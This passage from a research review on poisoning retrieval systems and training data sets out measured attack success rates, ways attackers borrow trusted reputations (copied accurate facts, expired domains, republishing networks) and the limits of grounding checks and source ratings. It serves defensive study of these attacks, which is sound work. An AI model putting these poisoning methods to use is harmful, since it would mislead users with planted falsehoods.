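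The collections in *ToxicRAG* were often tiny. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed 100 planted documents with 115 to 127 clean passages, so almost half of the collection was planted. With 9,139 clean passages from MS MARCO, the top five results included a planted document for 66% of questions, and the attack succeeded 61% to 63% of the time. Lu and colleagues say their results don't apply to the full collections. But a large collection doesn't guarantee protection. When Zou and colleagues planted five passages per question among 21 million passages from Wikipedia, their attack succeeded 94% to 100% of the time.

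The main experiments also chose passages by how well their text matched the question, without considering who had published them. A search engine that considered a site's reputation could rank an unknown page much lower, making the attacker's text less likely to reach the reader.

Most of the questions had short factual answers, such as a name or a date. *PoisonedRAG* instructed the reader to answer briefly from the supplied passages, and to say "I don't know" if they didn't contain the answer, so a reader that repeated a false passage was partly following instructions. Systems that can search several times before answering may do somewhat better. Against an agent of this kind, the attack's success rate fell to 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS MARCO.

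The models that read the retrieved passages were mostly small or old. Qwen2.5-7B, the main one in the Li experiments, answered only 32.8% of the Natural Questions correctly without an attack. The newer Qwen3.5-9B gave the false answer in 52.8% of cases where it received at least one planted passage, compared with 57.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. This was a single run with the newer model's reasoning mode switched off, so it doesn't show whether longer reasoning would help.

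More capable models did not always do better. GPT-4o resisted the plain altered documents better than GPT-3.5 did, but in the Yu experiments it endorsed false claims on 38% of the Natural Questions, compared with 4% for DeepSeek-Chat and 6% for Qwen2.5-32B. Yu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o being more ready to follow what it reads. None of these papers reports results for the leading models of 2026, so the success rates are best treated as evidence of a weakness in the design of retrieval systems, not as estimates for current products.

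Fact-checking systems can have the same weakness. Zou and colleagues also tried their attack on FEVER, a benchmark in which a model searches for evidence and decides whether it supports a claim. They planted five passages per claim, and for 97 of 100 claims the model gave the wrong verdict they had chosen.

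## Tests of checking claims against trusted references

Researchers have mostly tested grounding checks on chatbots' answers and small sets of search results, which contain far less text to compare with a trusted reference than a training corpus does.

### Why the text alone isn't enough

Suppose that planted and true passages were written in exactly the same way. A detector that read only the text would then flag both at the same rate, so its sensitivity *s* would equal its false alarm rate. The precision formula reduces to

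precision = sπ / (sπ + s(1 − π)) = π

which is what someone would get by picking documents at random.

In a similar situation, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIT*, had a language model write short misleading passages about claims from four fact-checking benchmarks, covering general knowledge, science, climate and health. FakeWatch, a classifier trained to recognise fake news, caught 53 of 2,000 planted passages, missing 97% of them, and wrongly flagged 2 of 2,000 clean ones.

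The researchers also tried anomaly detectors, which look for text that differs from the rest of a collection. On 100 planted and 100 clean passages, the best one was right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Counting shared words didn't cleanly separate the two groups either.

In the bushfire example, "Police charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires" and "Police arrested 183 people for arson" are equally fluent and would fit equally well in a news report, so a detector can tell which is false only if it has access to what the police announced.

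### How a grounding check works

A grounding check usually has four steps. The checker splits a text into separate claims, searches a reference for evidence about each one, judges whether the evidence supports the claim, and decides what to do with the text.

The sentence "Police in New South Wales arrested 183 people for arson, 40 of them juveniles" contains two claims, one about the arrests and one about the juveniles. Splitting them matters because most of a poisoned document may be true, and a single verdict on all of it could miss the false part. The splitter must also keep enough context, since nobody can check "40 were juveniles" without knowing which group it refers to.

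The search should find the police announcement. If it finds only the Facebook posts, the false claim will appear to have support.

For the third step, many systems use a natural language inference model, a small language model trained to classify whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The announcement supports the claimed number of juveniles. It also contains the number 183, but that number refers to legal action, not arrests. A checker that relied on matching names and numbers would wrongly accept the claimed number of arrests too.

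The last step is hardest when the reference neither supports nor contradicts a claim. A checker that removes only contradicted claims will miss planted claims on subjects the reference doesn't cover, while one that keeps only supported claims will discard true statements that are new or obscure. Judging evidence more accurately can't solve this problem, because the reference contains no evidence about these claims.

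### Faithful answers and true answers

Developers of retrieval systems often measure faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved documents support. This grounding check uses the retrieved documents as the reference, so it catches claims that the model made up but passes an answer copied from a poisoned document.

For example, suppose an answer makes ten claims, nine from accurate documents and one from a poisoned document. Its faithfulness is 100%, although only 90% of it is true. If the model had ignored the poisoned document and given the correct fact from memory, the answer would have been entirely true but only 90% faithful. A developer comparing systems by faithfulness alone would prefer the one that repeated the falsehood.

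To test whether a claim is true, the checker needs a reference that the attacker couldn't have changed, such as a curated database, a fixed set of official documents, or what a model learned before the attack.

### Medical knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between concepts, such as a drug linked to a disease by "treats". Alber and colleagues, in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, used one to screen what their models wrote. According to a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the screen had a recall of 91.9% and an F1 score of 85.7%. Recall is another name for sensitivity, so the screen caught about 92% of the harmful content. F1 combines recall R with precision P:

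F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Solving for precision gives

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.857 × 0.919 / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80

So roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. This isn't enough to calculate the share of harmless text that was flagged, which also depends on how much of the tested text was harmful. That share would be about 23% if half the text was harmful, but about 2.5% if only a tenth was.

The screen checked the models' output. On training documents, where poison would be much rarer, its precision would be far lower.

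*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later checker, FAITH, in more detail. FAITH uses GPT-4o to reduce an answer to triplets, each consisting of two medical concepts and the relation between them. It then matches the concepts to entries in the Unified Medical Language System, a graph with 3.4 million concepts and more than 23 million links. The matching handles synonyms and different spellings, such as "haemoptysis" and "hemoptysis".

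FAITH scores each claim using the shortest path between its two concepts in the graph. Shorter paths score higher, as do paths whose links are close in meaning to the claimed relation. The meaning matters because "indication" and "contraindication" both connect a drug directly to a disease but have opposite implications for a patient. Paths through very general concepts score lower. The answer's score is the average of its claims' scores.

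Twenty British clinicians graded answers to 16 medical questions. FAITH's scores correlated with their judgements at 0.70, compared with 0.08 for BLEU, an older measure of overlap with a reference answer. The clinicians also marked the most incorrect claim in each flawed explanation. FAITH identified those claims with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59, so it missed about four in ten. In 83.6% of the explanations, the marked claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims, which would help a human reviewer decide which claims to check first.

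Averaging the scores of an answer's claims can hide a single planted claim. If nine claims score 0.6 and one scores −0.4, the average is still 0.5. A defender should look at the lowest score as well as the average.

Facts missing from the graph are a bigger problem. When FAITH can't match a concept to the graph, it labels the claim unverifiable and leaves it out of the average. A false claim about a drug too new to be in the graph would therefore not lower the score. Small changes to numbers could also go undetected, since a link showing that a drug treats a disease doesn't show whether the right dose is 5 or 50 milligrams.

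FAITH also performed worse when Zhou and colleagues deleted 20% of the graph's concepts at random, or added 20% false links. An attacker would try to add one particular false link, which might leave average performance unchanged. Developers build some biomedical graphs from published papers, and Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, investigated whether someone could corrupt these graphs with text written by a language model. Graphs built automatically from the literature need protection from planted claims, just as training corpora do.

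### Language models as fact-checkers

A language model can check claims on subjects for which nobody has built a graph. Early results from models working without references were mixed. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, gave five models 61,514 claims that professional fact-checkers had rated. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73%, but gave no verdict on 43% of the claims. All the models misclassified claims phrased as facts more often than those phrased as opinions, which is discouraging because planted claims are usually phrased as facts.

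*MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used texts much closer to a semantically clean falsehood. The benchmark has 1,058 correct Chinese medical texts and 1,058 that each contain one error. For example, one text lists intermittent cardiac arrest among otherwise accurate symptoms of varicose veins. The researchers tested 20 models and gave some of them relevant passages from a reference collection. Because the two groups are the same size, the published precision and recall are enough to calculate the false alarm rate.

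| Checker | Texts with an error flagged | Correct texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no references | 91% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1, three reference passages | 87% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1, several copies working together | 98% | 83% |
| XiaoYi (a medical model), no references | 76% | 38% |
| XiaoYi, three reference passages | 78% | 31% |

References reduced false alarms, while discussion among several copies of a model increased them. He and colleagues suggest that an agent in such a discussion visibly contributes when it proposes an error, but adds nothing distinctive when it agrees that a text is correct. Giving two other models more time to reason also led them to report errors that weren't there.

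F1 scores make these checkers seem better than they are. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.685 without references, but a checker that flagged every text would have scored 0.667. Three medical professionals averaged 0.752.

These rates would be lower on ordinary medical text, because the researchers had removed every text that a group of seven models all classified correctly, leaving the harder ones. The models are also old, and newer ones probably know more medicine.

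The choice of reference matters as well as its quality. The reference passages in the table came from the same collection as the test texts. When the researchers instead used journals, clinical guidelines and other authoritative sources, DeepSeek-R1 located 71% of the errors, compared with 76% when it had no references. These sources were reliable but often didn't address the specific claim, and the researchers think loosely related passages made the model more likely to accept errors.

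Models were better at spotting fabricated misinformation than errors in encyclopedia-style text, so a detector tested mainly on sensational fake news will probably do worse on planted claims in neutral prose than it did in testing. The best models made some of their mistakes because they relied on outdated medical knowledge. A checker that does the same could reject an accurate new guideline and accept a false claim that matches the old one.

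### Filtering by the model's own knowledge

A developer without a good reference might use the model itself as one. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares two ways of filtering text before fine-tuning, both of which split the text into claims. The external filter keeps claims supported by a trusted document, usually from Wikipedia. The internal filter keeps claims classified as true by a probe of the model's internal activity, like those in the Slocum experiments.

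The researchers fine-tuned three models with about 7B parameters to write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. For biographies by Mistral-7B, the share of correct claims was:

| Fine-tuning text | Correct claims in new biographies |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 29.6% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% |
| The model's own text, external filter | 69.5% |
| The model's own text, internal filter | 76.6% |

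The internal filter did best even though the text it kept was less accurate than the Wikipedia text, probably because fine-tuning on facts a model hasn't already learned can lead it to generate false claims. The fine-tuned models also gave much less detail and often declined to answer.

The experiment was about reducing accidental errors and included no planted claims. The internal filter is partly circular as a defence against poisoning, because the internal signs of uncertainty largely disappear once a model has trained on a false fact. The filter may therefore keep a planted claim that the model has already learned.

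The probe isn't independent of trusted documents either. The researchers trained it on the external filter's verdicts, then used the same checking program to score the final models. Any systematic error in that program could therefore have affected both the training and the evaluation.

An internal filter may also reject true claims that the model hasn't learned, the same problem that arises when an earlier model is the detector. Llama-2's probe classified every claim from the Wikipedia biographies as unsupported.

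### When the evidence is poisoned

Most automatic fact-checkers search a large collection for evidence instead of using a small, protected reference. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of planting passages in that collection. For each benchmark, they chose 100 claims that GPT-4o had judged correctly from clean evidence and tried to reverse its verdicts. The passages contained no instructions, but each began with search terms that made it easier to find.

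With five planted passages per claim, the fact-checker gave the wrong verdict 75% of the time on average across 11 models, even though at least half of the ten passages it received were clean. With a single planted passage, GPT-4o gave the wrong verdict on 21% to 48% of claims, depending on the benchmark. An agent that wrote its own queries and could search repeatedly did no better. It was wrong 88% to 94% of the time with five planted passages per claim and five results per search.

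Claims with little existing evidence were the easiest to manipulate. The researchers sampled separate groups of general-knowledge claims and planted five passages for each claim. The attack succeeded on 52% of the claims that GPT-4o had judged correctly both with and without clean evidence, and on 98% of those for which it had answered "not enough information" both times. A poisoned collection is therefore most dangerous on obscure subjects, where the model most needs outside evidence.

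Judging each passage separately raised the attack success rate by an average of 21 points. The researchers suggest this happened because a genuine passage often contains only part of the evidence and leads to a verdict of "not enough information" on its own, while the planted passages were written to settle the question.

Asking the fact-checker to explain its verdict didn't prevent the errors. In every successful attack, the explanation stated the wrong verdict, although some explanations were hedged. In one case the model rejected the planted passage in its explanation and still gave the attacker's verdict. A second check could catch contradictions like that, but not cases where the explanation and the verdict are both wrong.

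In *GPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of poisoning evidence on 638 claims about subjects such as politics, science and medicine. A fact-checker received three documents about each claim and chose among six verdicts, from true to false, plus "uncertain". The researchers replaced one, two or all three documents with poisoned ones. On average, changing a decisive name, number, date or causal relation in a real article did the most damage. These edited articles are very close to semantically clean falsehoods.

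The researchers tested four checking methods. "Direct" asks a model for a single judgement. RAFTS builds arguments for and against the claim, SAFE splits it into individual facts, and STEEL assesses the evidence in several stages. The table shows the results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Method | Correct, clean evidence | Correct, one of three articles edited | Correct, all three edited | Tokens per correct verdict, clean | Tokens per correct verdict, one edited |
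|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 52.7% | 39.2% | 8.8% | 2,000 | 3,290 |
| RAFTS | 49.8% | 31.5% | 12.2% | 4,280 | 7,910 |
| SAFE | 46.2% | 27.1% | 5.6% | 8,430 | 16,320 |
| STEEL | 52.5% | 30.6% | 9.4% | 2,890 | 9,850 |

Accuracy was low even with clean evidence because a verdict had to match the correct label exactly, out of six possible labels. When the researchers gave partial credit for near misses, the direct method scored 84 out of 100 with clean evidence and 67 with one edited article. Some of the lost accuracy in the table therefore came from small shifts, such as from "true" to "mostly true".

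The simplest method used the fewest resources and was the most accurate when one article had been edited. Splitting a claim into individual facts gave no general protection, because the model compared each fact with the same poisoned evidence. Splitting helps a checker find which part of a text is wrong only if the checker's reference is correct.

STEEL had an advantage against poisoned documents that contained instructions to the checker. With GPT-5.4, its accuracy fell only from 53.9% to 42.8% when all three documents contained such instructions. It fell to 6.3% when all three were edited articles, so a system that has learned to ignore instructions in its sources can still accept a false number in them.

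### Falling back on what the model knows

In *MIRAGE*, Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a defence that detects bad evidence in retrieved documents and has the language model answer from memory instead. It treats each sentence in the documents as a claim and uses a natural language inference model to find claims from different documents that support or contradict each other. It also searches for evidence against the most prominent claims. If the remaining claims are consistent enough and come from enough different websites, the language model answers from them. Otherwise, it gets none of the documents.

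The researchers tested this on passages that GPT-4o-mini had changed slightly. The model altered one fact, such as a year or a name, reversed the meaning of a statement, invented details, or used true statements in a misleading way. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's average factuality score out of 100, which depends on how accurate its answers are and how many correct claims they contain.

| Retrieved passages | Without the defence | With the defence |
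|---|---|---|
| All clean | 85.3 | 87.6 |
| Half altered | 53.9 | 83.4 |
| All altered | 39.9 | 78.0 |

The model scored 75.9 with no documents, so without the defence, retrieving a half-altered set was much worse than retrieving nothing. When all the passages were altered, the defence blocked them every time, and the score of 78.0 mainly reflects what the model already knew. Falling back on that knowledge would be much less useful for a question about last week's news, or for a falsehood the model had also learned in pretraining.

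The defence also wrongly blocked the documents for 12.8% of clean queries. Even so, the average score on clean documents rose slightly, which suggests that the blocking did little harm on these questions.

Passages altered separately probably contradicted each other more than passages from a coordinated campaign would. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that falsehoods repeated across sources may look trustworthy, and that their method can miss falsehoods that rely on omission.

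### True statements and one-sided selection

A poisoned document doesn't have to contain a false claim. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted documents that each argued for only one side of a controversial issue. The study covered 42 topics, with five questions on each. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents and, after review, judged that all 252 contained verifiable claims supported by their sources.

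A separate model classified each answer as for the proposition (+1), neutral (0) or against it (−1), and the researchers averaged the scores. They took the topics from ProCon, which covers both sides of public debates, and measured the dose as the share of documents about each topic that were planted.

| Average planted share | Documents in favour planted | Documents against planted |
|---|---|---|
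| 6.4% | +0.12 | −0.13 |
| 11.9% | +0.23 | −0.20 |
| 14.4% | +0.30 | −0.23 |
| 18.9% | +0.37 | −0.33 |

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the answers, and four models from other companies also shifted towards the planted side. Both columns used the same questions, so a bias the model already had can't explain the gap between them.

A grounding check would find support for every statement in these documents, and an answer based on them could also score well on faithfulness. The documents mislead by omission, as a bushfire post could if it accurately reported how many people faced legal action but left out how few were charged with deliberately lighting fires.

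Yang and colleagues' defence sorts the search results by viewpoint, then gives the model two documents in favour, two against and one neutral, and tells it to weigh both sides. At the highest dose, this reduced the average to +0.02 in both directions. The instruction alone was much less effective, leaving +0.26 and −0.29, because it didn't add the missing arguments. Sorting 20 documents on a graphics processor added about 1.5% to the time needed to write an answer.

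This approach suits questions on which both sides have a reasonable case. On a factual question, the same rule would reserve two places for documents supporting a false answer, even if they were the only two in the search results. The system would first have to decide whether a disagreement is about facts or values, and such distinctions are still difficult for models.

### False alarms and cost

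As an example of low precision in practice, suppose a training corpus contains one billion documents, 1,000 of them poisoned, and a check has a sensitivity of 92% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The sensitivity is close to the medical screen's recall, but the false alarm rate is far lower than any in the MedFact table.

The check would flag 920 poisoned documents and about 10 million clean ones, so only about one flag in 11,000 would be correct. At one minute per flagged document, one person would need about 80 years of full-time work to review them all. For even half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be below one in a million.

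The developer could instead delete everything flagged without reading it. That would remove about 1% of the corpus, much less than ordinary quality filters discard, and leave 80 of the 1,000 poisoned documents. But the false alarms would probably be concentrated among new discoveries, obscure subjects and articles that quote a false claim to rebut it, which are some of the documents most important for training a model. Deletion might be a good trade if the false alarms were spread evenly. At DeepSeek-R1's 49% false alarm rate with references, the developer would lose about half of the corpus.

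Checking only the riskiest subjects would improve precision, but the developer would have to guess in advance which subject the attacker would target. If all 1,000 poisoned documents were among one million about vaccines, the same check would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and roughly one flag in 12 would be correct.

The amount of computation needed is another obstacle. In the GPE results on clean evidence, the direct method used about 1,050 tokens per claim and SAFE about 3,900. If each of the billion documents contained ten claims, checking them all would take about 10 trillion tokens with the direct method and 39 trillion with SAFE, which is more than twice the size of Llama 3's training corpus. These totals exclude the search for evidence. Small checking programs, such as the inference model in MIRAGE, would need much less computation per claim.

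Search results are a more manageable target. Suppose a system retrieves five passages for each question, and one question in 1,000 has a poisoned passage among them. Over a million questions, the check would catch 920 of the 1,000 poisoned passages. It would also flag at least one clean passage for about 4.9% of the unaffected questions, since

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049

That is about 49,000 questions, so most alarms would still be false. But each false alarm would do little harm, because the system could drop the passage and answer from the other four, or use more computing power for a second check. It could also check only the claims that appear in the final answer. For an answer with five claims, the direct method would use about 5,300 tokens, which is reasonable for medical or legal advice but could be too much for every casual question.

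## Tests of source reputation as a signal

Rating publishers takes much less work than checking every claim, because one rating covers everything on a site. A rating can stop a planted claim only if it is roughly right, the model gives it weight, and the attacker can't publish under a trusted name.

### Ways to estimate a source's reliability

Organisations such as NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check rate news sites using human reviewers. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) used a composite of several sets of ratings, which broadly agreed about the sites they shared. That suggests the ratings measure something real, although the raters could share blind spots. Ratings can also go out of date. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) began with 7,715 English-language news domains that NewsGuard had rated, but only 2,302 were active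 and had enough text on their home pages to use.

Search engines need scores for far more sites than people can review. PageRank, Google's original method, gives a page a high score if many other high-scoring pages link to it. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) points out that links mostly measure popularity. Gossip sites tend to have high PageRank scores, while some little-known sites are very accurate.

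Another method assigns authority by type of site. Zhong, Cai and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the Chinese search company Baidu, describe a rule in *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* that gives government sites, company sites and verified individuals different authority levels. The level stays the same whatever the user asks. The researchers consider this inadequate for AI search because a generally authoritative source may be a poor one for a particular fact. In the bushfire case, the New South Wales police knew how many people they had charged, but their website would be a weak source on how much drought contributed to the fires.

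Dong and colleagues, who worked at Google, proposed scoring a site by the accuracy of its own facts. They define knowledge-based trust as the probability that a site gives the correct value for a fact, provided that it gives one at all. Programs first extract facts from its pages as triplets, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The system then estimates the probability that each fact is correct, partly from what other sites state and how accurate those sites seem to be. A site's score is roughly the average of these probabilities:

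A = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Suppose the programs extract five facts from a site, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20. The site's score is their average, 4.00 / 5, or 0.80. If a program misread the site when it extracted the last "fact", the system should leave that fact out, which raises the score to 0.95.

Such misreadings are far more common than errors on the sites themselves. In an example from the paper, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. Five extraction programs of varying quality produce 12 readings of each nationality from these pages, so counting the readings gives a tie. The researchers' method avoids this false tie by estimating the quality of each program as well as the accuracy of each site. They applied it to 2.8 billion extracted facts and scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites.

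A single planted claim would hardly change such a score. A site with 199 correct facts and one falsehood would score 99.5%. An attacker could reach that score by copying 199 facts from an encyclopedia onto a new site and adding one false claim. The method also works best on simple facts, and a triplet might not capture the difference between legal action and arrest in the bushfire claim.

Language models can also rate sources, and their ratings are useful but far from precise. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate news outlets, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the composite of human ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking.

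### How models weigh different kinds of source

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether the name of a source affects which claim a model accepts. They created 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions of invented people, buildings, organisations and other things, so that the models couldn't already know the answer. The descriptions in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers attributed them to different sources and measured how much this changed the probability of each answer in 13 open models with 3B to 72B parameters.

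Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals, whether named people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. This ranking is a sensible starting point, but all the sources were fictional, so an agency called "Civil Registry" plus an invented place gained influence from its name alone. An attacker could also make up such a name.

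Repetition could overturn the ranking. The researchers set a government source against social media users and repeated the users' claim in different ways:

| Presentation of the social media claim | Average shift in preference (points) |
|---|---|
| Two copies, each from a different user | 33.9 |
| Two copies, both from the same user | 30.0 |
| One copy, attributed to two users | 6.2 |

When the social media claim appeared twice, every model preferred it, even if both copies came from one user. When it appeared once but was attributed to two users, the models still preferred the government's claim. They were responding mainly to the repeated text, and much less to the number of people behind it. A network of sites that republish the same material, such as the pro-Russian Pravda network, could exploit this weakness.

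Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to give the same answer when text was repeated as it had given without the repetition, and combined this training with a prompt about credibility. When an unattributed claim appeared twice against a government source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. With a social media claim, it fell by 78.3%.

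The trained model kept 72.5% of its original preference for government sources over unattributed claims. The method also worked on types of source that weren't in the training data, but the researchers tested it on only one small model. They acknowledge that deleting duplicates would have solved the problem in their simple setting. Real campaigns can reword a claim, which makes duplicates harder to find, and the researchers don't know whether their training would work on reworded claims.

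### Knowing about a source without using the knowledge

Ashkinaze and colleagues used a benchmark called Learn2Discern to test how models respond to numbers attributed to real news outlets. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as the ratio of pupils to teachers in a given country and year. They then told each model that a named outlet had given a number, and asked again. The number was the true answer multiplied by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3. The test covered 132 outlets and nearly 670,000 trials.

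If models took the outlets' reliability into account, they should have changed their answers more for the more reliable outlets. In matched comparisons, they did so only 51–52% of the time, barely more than chance. The size of the change was only weakly correlated with an outlet's reliability (0.03) and popularity (0.07).

Newer and larger models were better at judging the numbers but no better at weighing the outlets. For example, GPT-5 kept a correct answer 92% of the time when an outlet contradicted it, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5.

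These results seem to conflict with the clear ranking in the Schuster experiments. One likely reason is that an invented agency's name shows what type of source it is, while judging a real newspaper requires knowing about that newspaper. The models in the Schuster tests also had no knowledge of their own to use, so the source label was almost the only thing that could favour one answer.

Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked the models to rate each outlet before answering again. The size of the change then had a correlation of 0.089 with the human ratings and 0.46 with the models' own ratings. The models thus used their own judgements to some extent when prompted to form them, but those judgements were often wrong, and the models applied them inconsistently.

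In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) found a similar gap using whole documents. They had a language model write about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the styles of different sources, from Encyclopedia Britannica to fan fiction, and labelled each document with a web address. The least reliable documents were rambling, conspiratorial texts from an unknown source. They told the models they tested to ignore untrustworthy documents, then gave them three tasks. The table shows how often the models failed when the untrustworthy document was one of the rambling texts.

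| Model | Bad document alone: repeated its claim | Bad document against the New York Times: failed to give the newspaper's answer | Summary of both: used the bad document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 43.0% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 16.8% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 99.7% | 5.7% | 31.3% |
| o3 | 100.0% | 4.7% | 42.3% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always followed the newspaper when the two documents disagreed, so it could evidently tell them apart. But when only the bad document had an answer, o3 repeated that answer every time instead of declining to answer. An attacker creates the same situation by planting a claim on a subject that nobody else has written about.

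Models sometimes produced a warning about a source and then used its claims anyway. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a fan fiction story wasn't a factual source, then included a grant programme from the story in its summary. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, especially since models that reason at length generally did best.

Fluent false text may also be harder to discount than the test suggests. Ahdritz and Kleiman inserted conflicting details, such as the colour of someone's shirt, into real articles from Reuters and from unreliable news sites. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 24.0% of these, compared with an average of 9.3% on the synthetic documents. The researchers think the similar writing styles made the articles harder to tell apart. Planted claims written like ordinary news would be harder to discount for the same reason.

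Models do use evidence about reliability when they are shown it. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, showed six models the records of two fictional villagers who forecast the level of a river. One had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Every model gave more credence to new forecasts from the better forecaster, by 15.5 to 41.1 points out of 100. Five of the six also trusted this forecaster more on unrelated natural causes, such as whether goat pens had caused a fever, but hardly any more on claims about spirits. An attacker could exploit this trust by publishing accurate weather reports for a year and then a false medical claim.

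### Assigned scores and estimated scores

A developer can calculate reliability scores separately and build them into the system. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, tested how much this approach depends on the quality of the scores. They added a false document, written by a language model, to the Wikipedia articles for each question. In one test, they gave every Wikipedia article a score of 10 and every false document a score of 1. In the other, a language model estimated the scores from the documents' content.

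An 8B Llama model answered 49.9% of HotpotQA questions correctly without the false document. Adding the document without scores reduced accuracy to 19.3%. The table shows the results with scores.

| Use of the scores | Assigned | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Include them in the prompt | 48.4% | 38.5% |
| Reduce the model's attention to low-scoring documents | 50.8% | 33.4% |
| ReliableRAG: score facts separately and build a chain of evidence | 53.4% | 40.3% |

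Even the simplest method undid nearly all the damage with perfect scores and about two-thirds with estimated scores. Removing low-scoring documents gave 38.6%, and the elaborate method added less than two points to that. The quality of the scores therefore mattered more than how the system used them.

The assigned scores are a best case that no real reputation system could match, because the researchers knew which documents were false. A falsehood planted in Wikipedia would have received a 10. The estimated scores don't test publisher ratings either, since the evaluating model scored documents by their claims, not their publishers. Given one Wikipedia document and one false document, the model would score the Wikipedia one higher about 86% of the time. The figure was only 67% for individual facts, partly because false documents also contain true facts.

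Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) tried a lighter approach in *ConflictScore*. Their system finds claims that some search results support and others contradict, then prompts the model to reconsider its answer. On TruthfulQA, this raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, from 82.60% to 85.03%. Also having a model first assess each document's trustworthiness raised accuracy to 85.19%, which is about one more correct answer on a test of roughly 800 questions. Liu and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it used ordinary search results without planted claims, so it provides almost no evidence on whether source reputation helps detect such claims.

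### Source labels in training

Pretraining usually mixes documents from many sites without telling the model where each came from. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that models must therefore distinguish sources mainly by style. A developer could instead place the web address or domain before each document, so the model learns what kind of text tends to follow each one.

Suppose that 300 documents from unreliable sites make a false claim and 100 from reliable sites contradict it. Without the sites' web addresses, three-quarters of the relevant training text supports the false claim. If each document included its address, the model could learn to associate the true version with the reliable sites, and a developer could try to get that version by putting one of their addresses in the prompt. But the model would also learn any false claim that a reliable site often repeated, because it would be learning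 what each site tends to publish. If a prompt contained no address, the model might still give the more common version.

According to Ahdritz and Kleiman, several teams have trained models with web domains or document identifiers, but only in small proofs of concept that left out the later training modern chatbots receive. They expect that more capable models trained this way could learn to weigh sources better. Their prediction is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that such training protects against planted claims.

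The fine-tuning experiments by Slocum and colleagues are less encouraging. Neither warning notices nor the names of well-known institutions made much difference to whether models absorbed plausible false claims. But those models hadn't first learned from millions of labelled documents that some labels go with more accurate text. A better test would pretrain a model on documents labelled with their web addresses, plant the same kind of claim under trusted and distrusted domains, and compare how much the model believes the claims from each group when the question contains no address.

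### How an attacker can borrow a good reputation

A domain rating also covers text that the publisher didn't write. A false comment below a newspaper article gets the newspaper's rating, and someone who buys an expired domain inherits its rating until the raters notice. Similarly, a preprint server hosts research papers before peer review, so its good reputation is weak evidence that a particular paper is right.

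An imitation news site may need little more than a plausible name to influence a model. Schuster and colleagues made up newspaper names from common patterns, such as "The Herald" with an invented town, and the models still trusted these newspapers more than individuals. Most models also slightly preferred a newspaper from the same place as the subject of the claim, which would help a fake local paper. A system could look up the site's actual address in a list of ratings instead of relying on its name, but it would still need a rule for unlisted sites.

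Reliable outlets also make mistakes. The headline "Arson arrest toll soars" came from News Corp, one of Australia's largest publishers, so a system that relied on prominence would have favoured the misleading version. In one of the ConflictScore tests, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it. It then switched to the wrong answer because several search results it treated as authoritative stated that chewing gum was illegal too.

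An outlet's average accuracy can be a poor guide to whether any one claim is true, particularly if an attacker chose the claim. A newspaper might be right 99% of the time and still publish a false story that an attacker planted.

Graf and colleagues propose three ways for developers to deal with text from outsiders:

- Extract comments separately from the main text, then delete them or filter them more strictly.
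- Flag pages that accept comments without an account, or give them less weight in training.
- Compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat it as riskier if new comments have appeared.

They didn't test any of these. Removing comments would deal directly with the attack they studied, but it would also remove useful discussions and wouldn't affect false articles. Comparing copies would miss a comment already there at the first crawl. It would also flag many honest comments, since active pages gain new ones all the time.

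Graf and colleagues also suggest that website owners could require accounts, limit how quickly people can post, and use better moderation tools. WordPress appears on 85.2% of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could protect many sites.

### Does reputation raise the attacker's cost?

Defenders of reputation checks can reply that even imperfect checks are useful because they force an attacker to do more work. The amount of extra work depends on the route the attacker takes.

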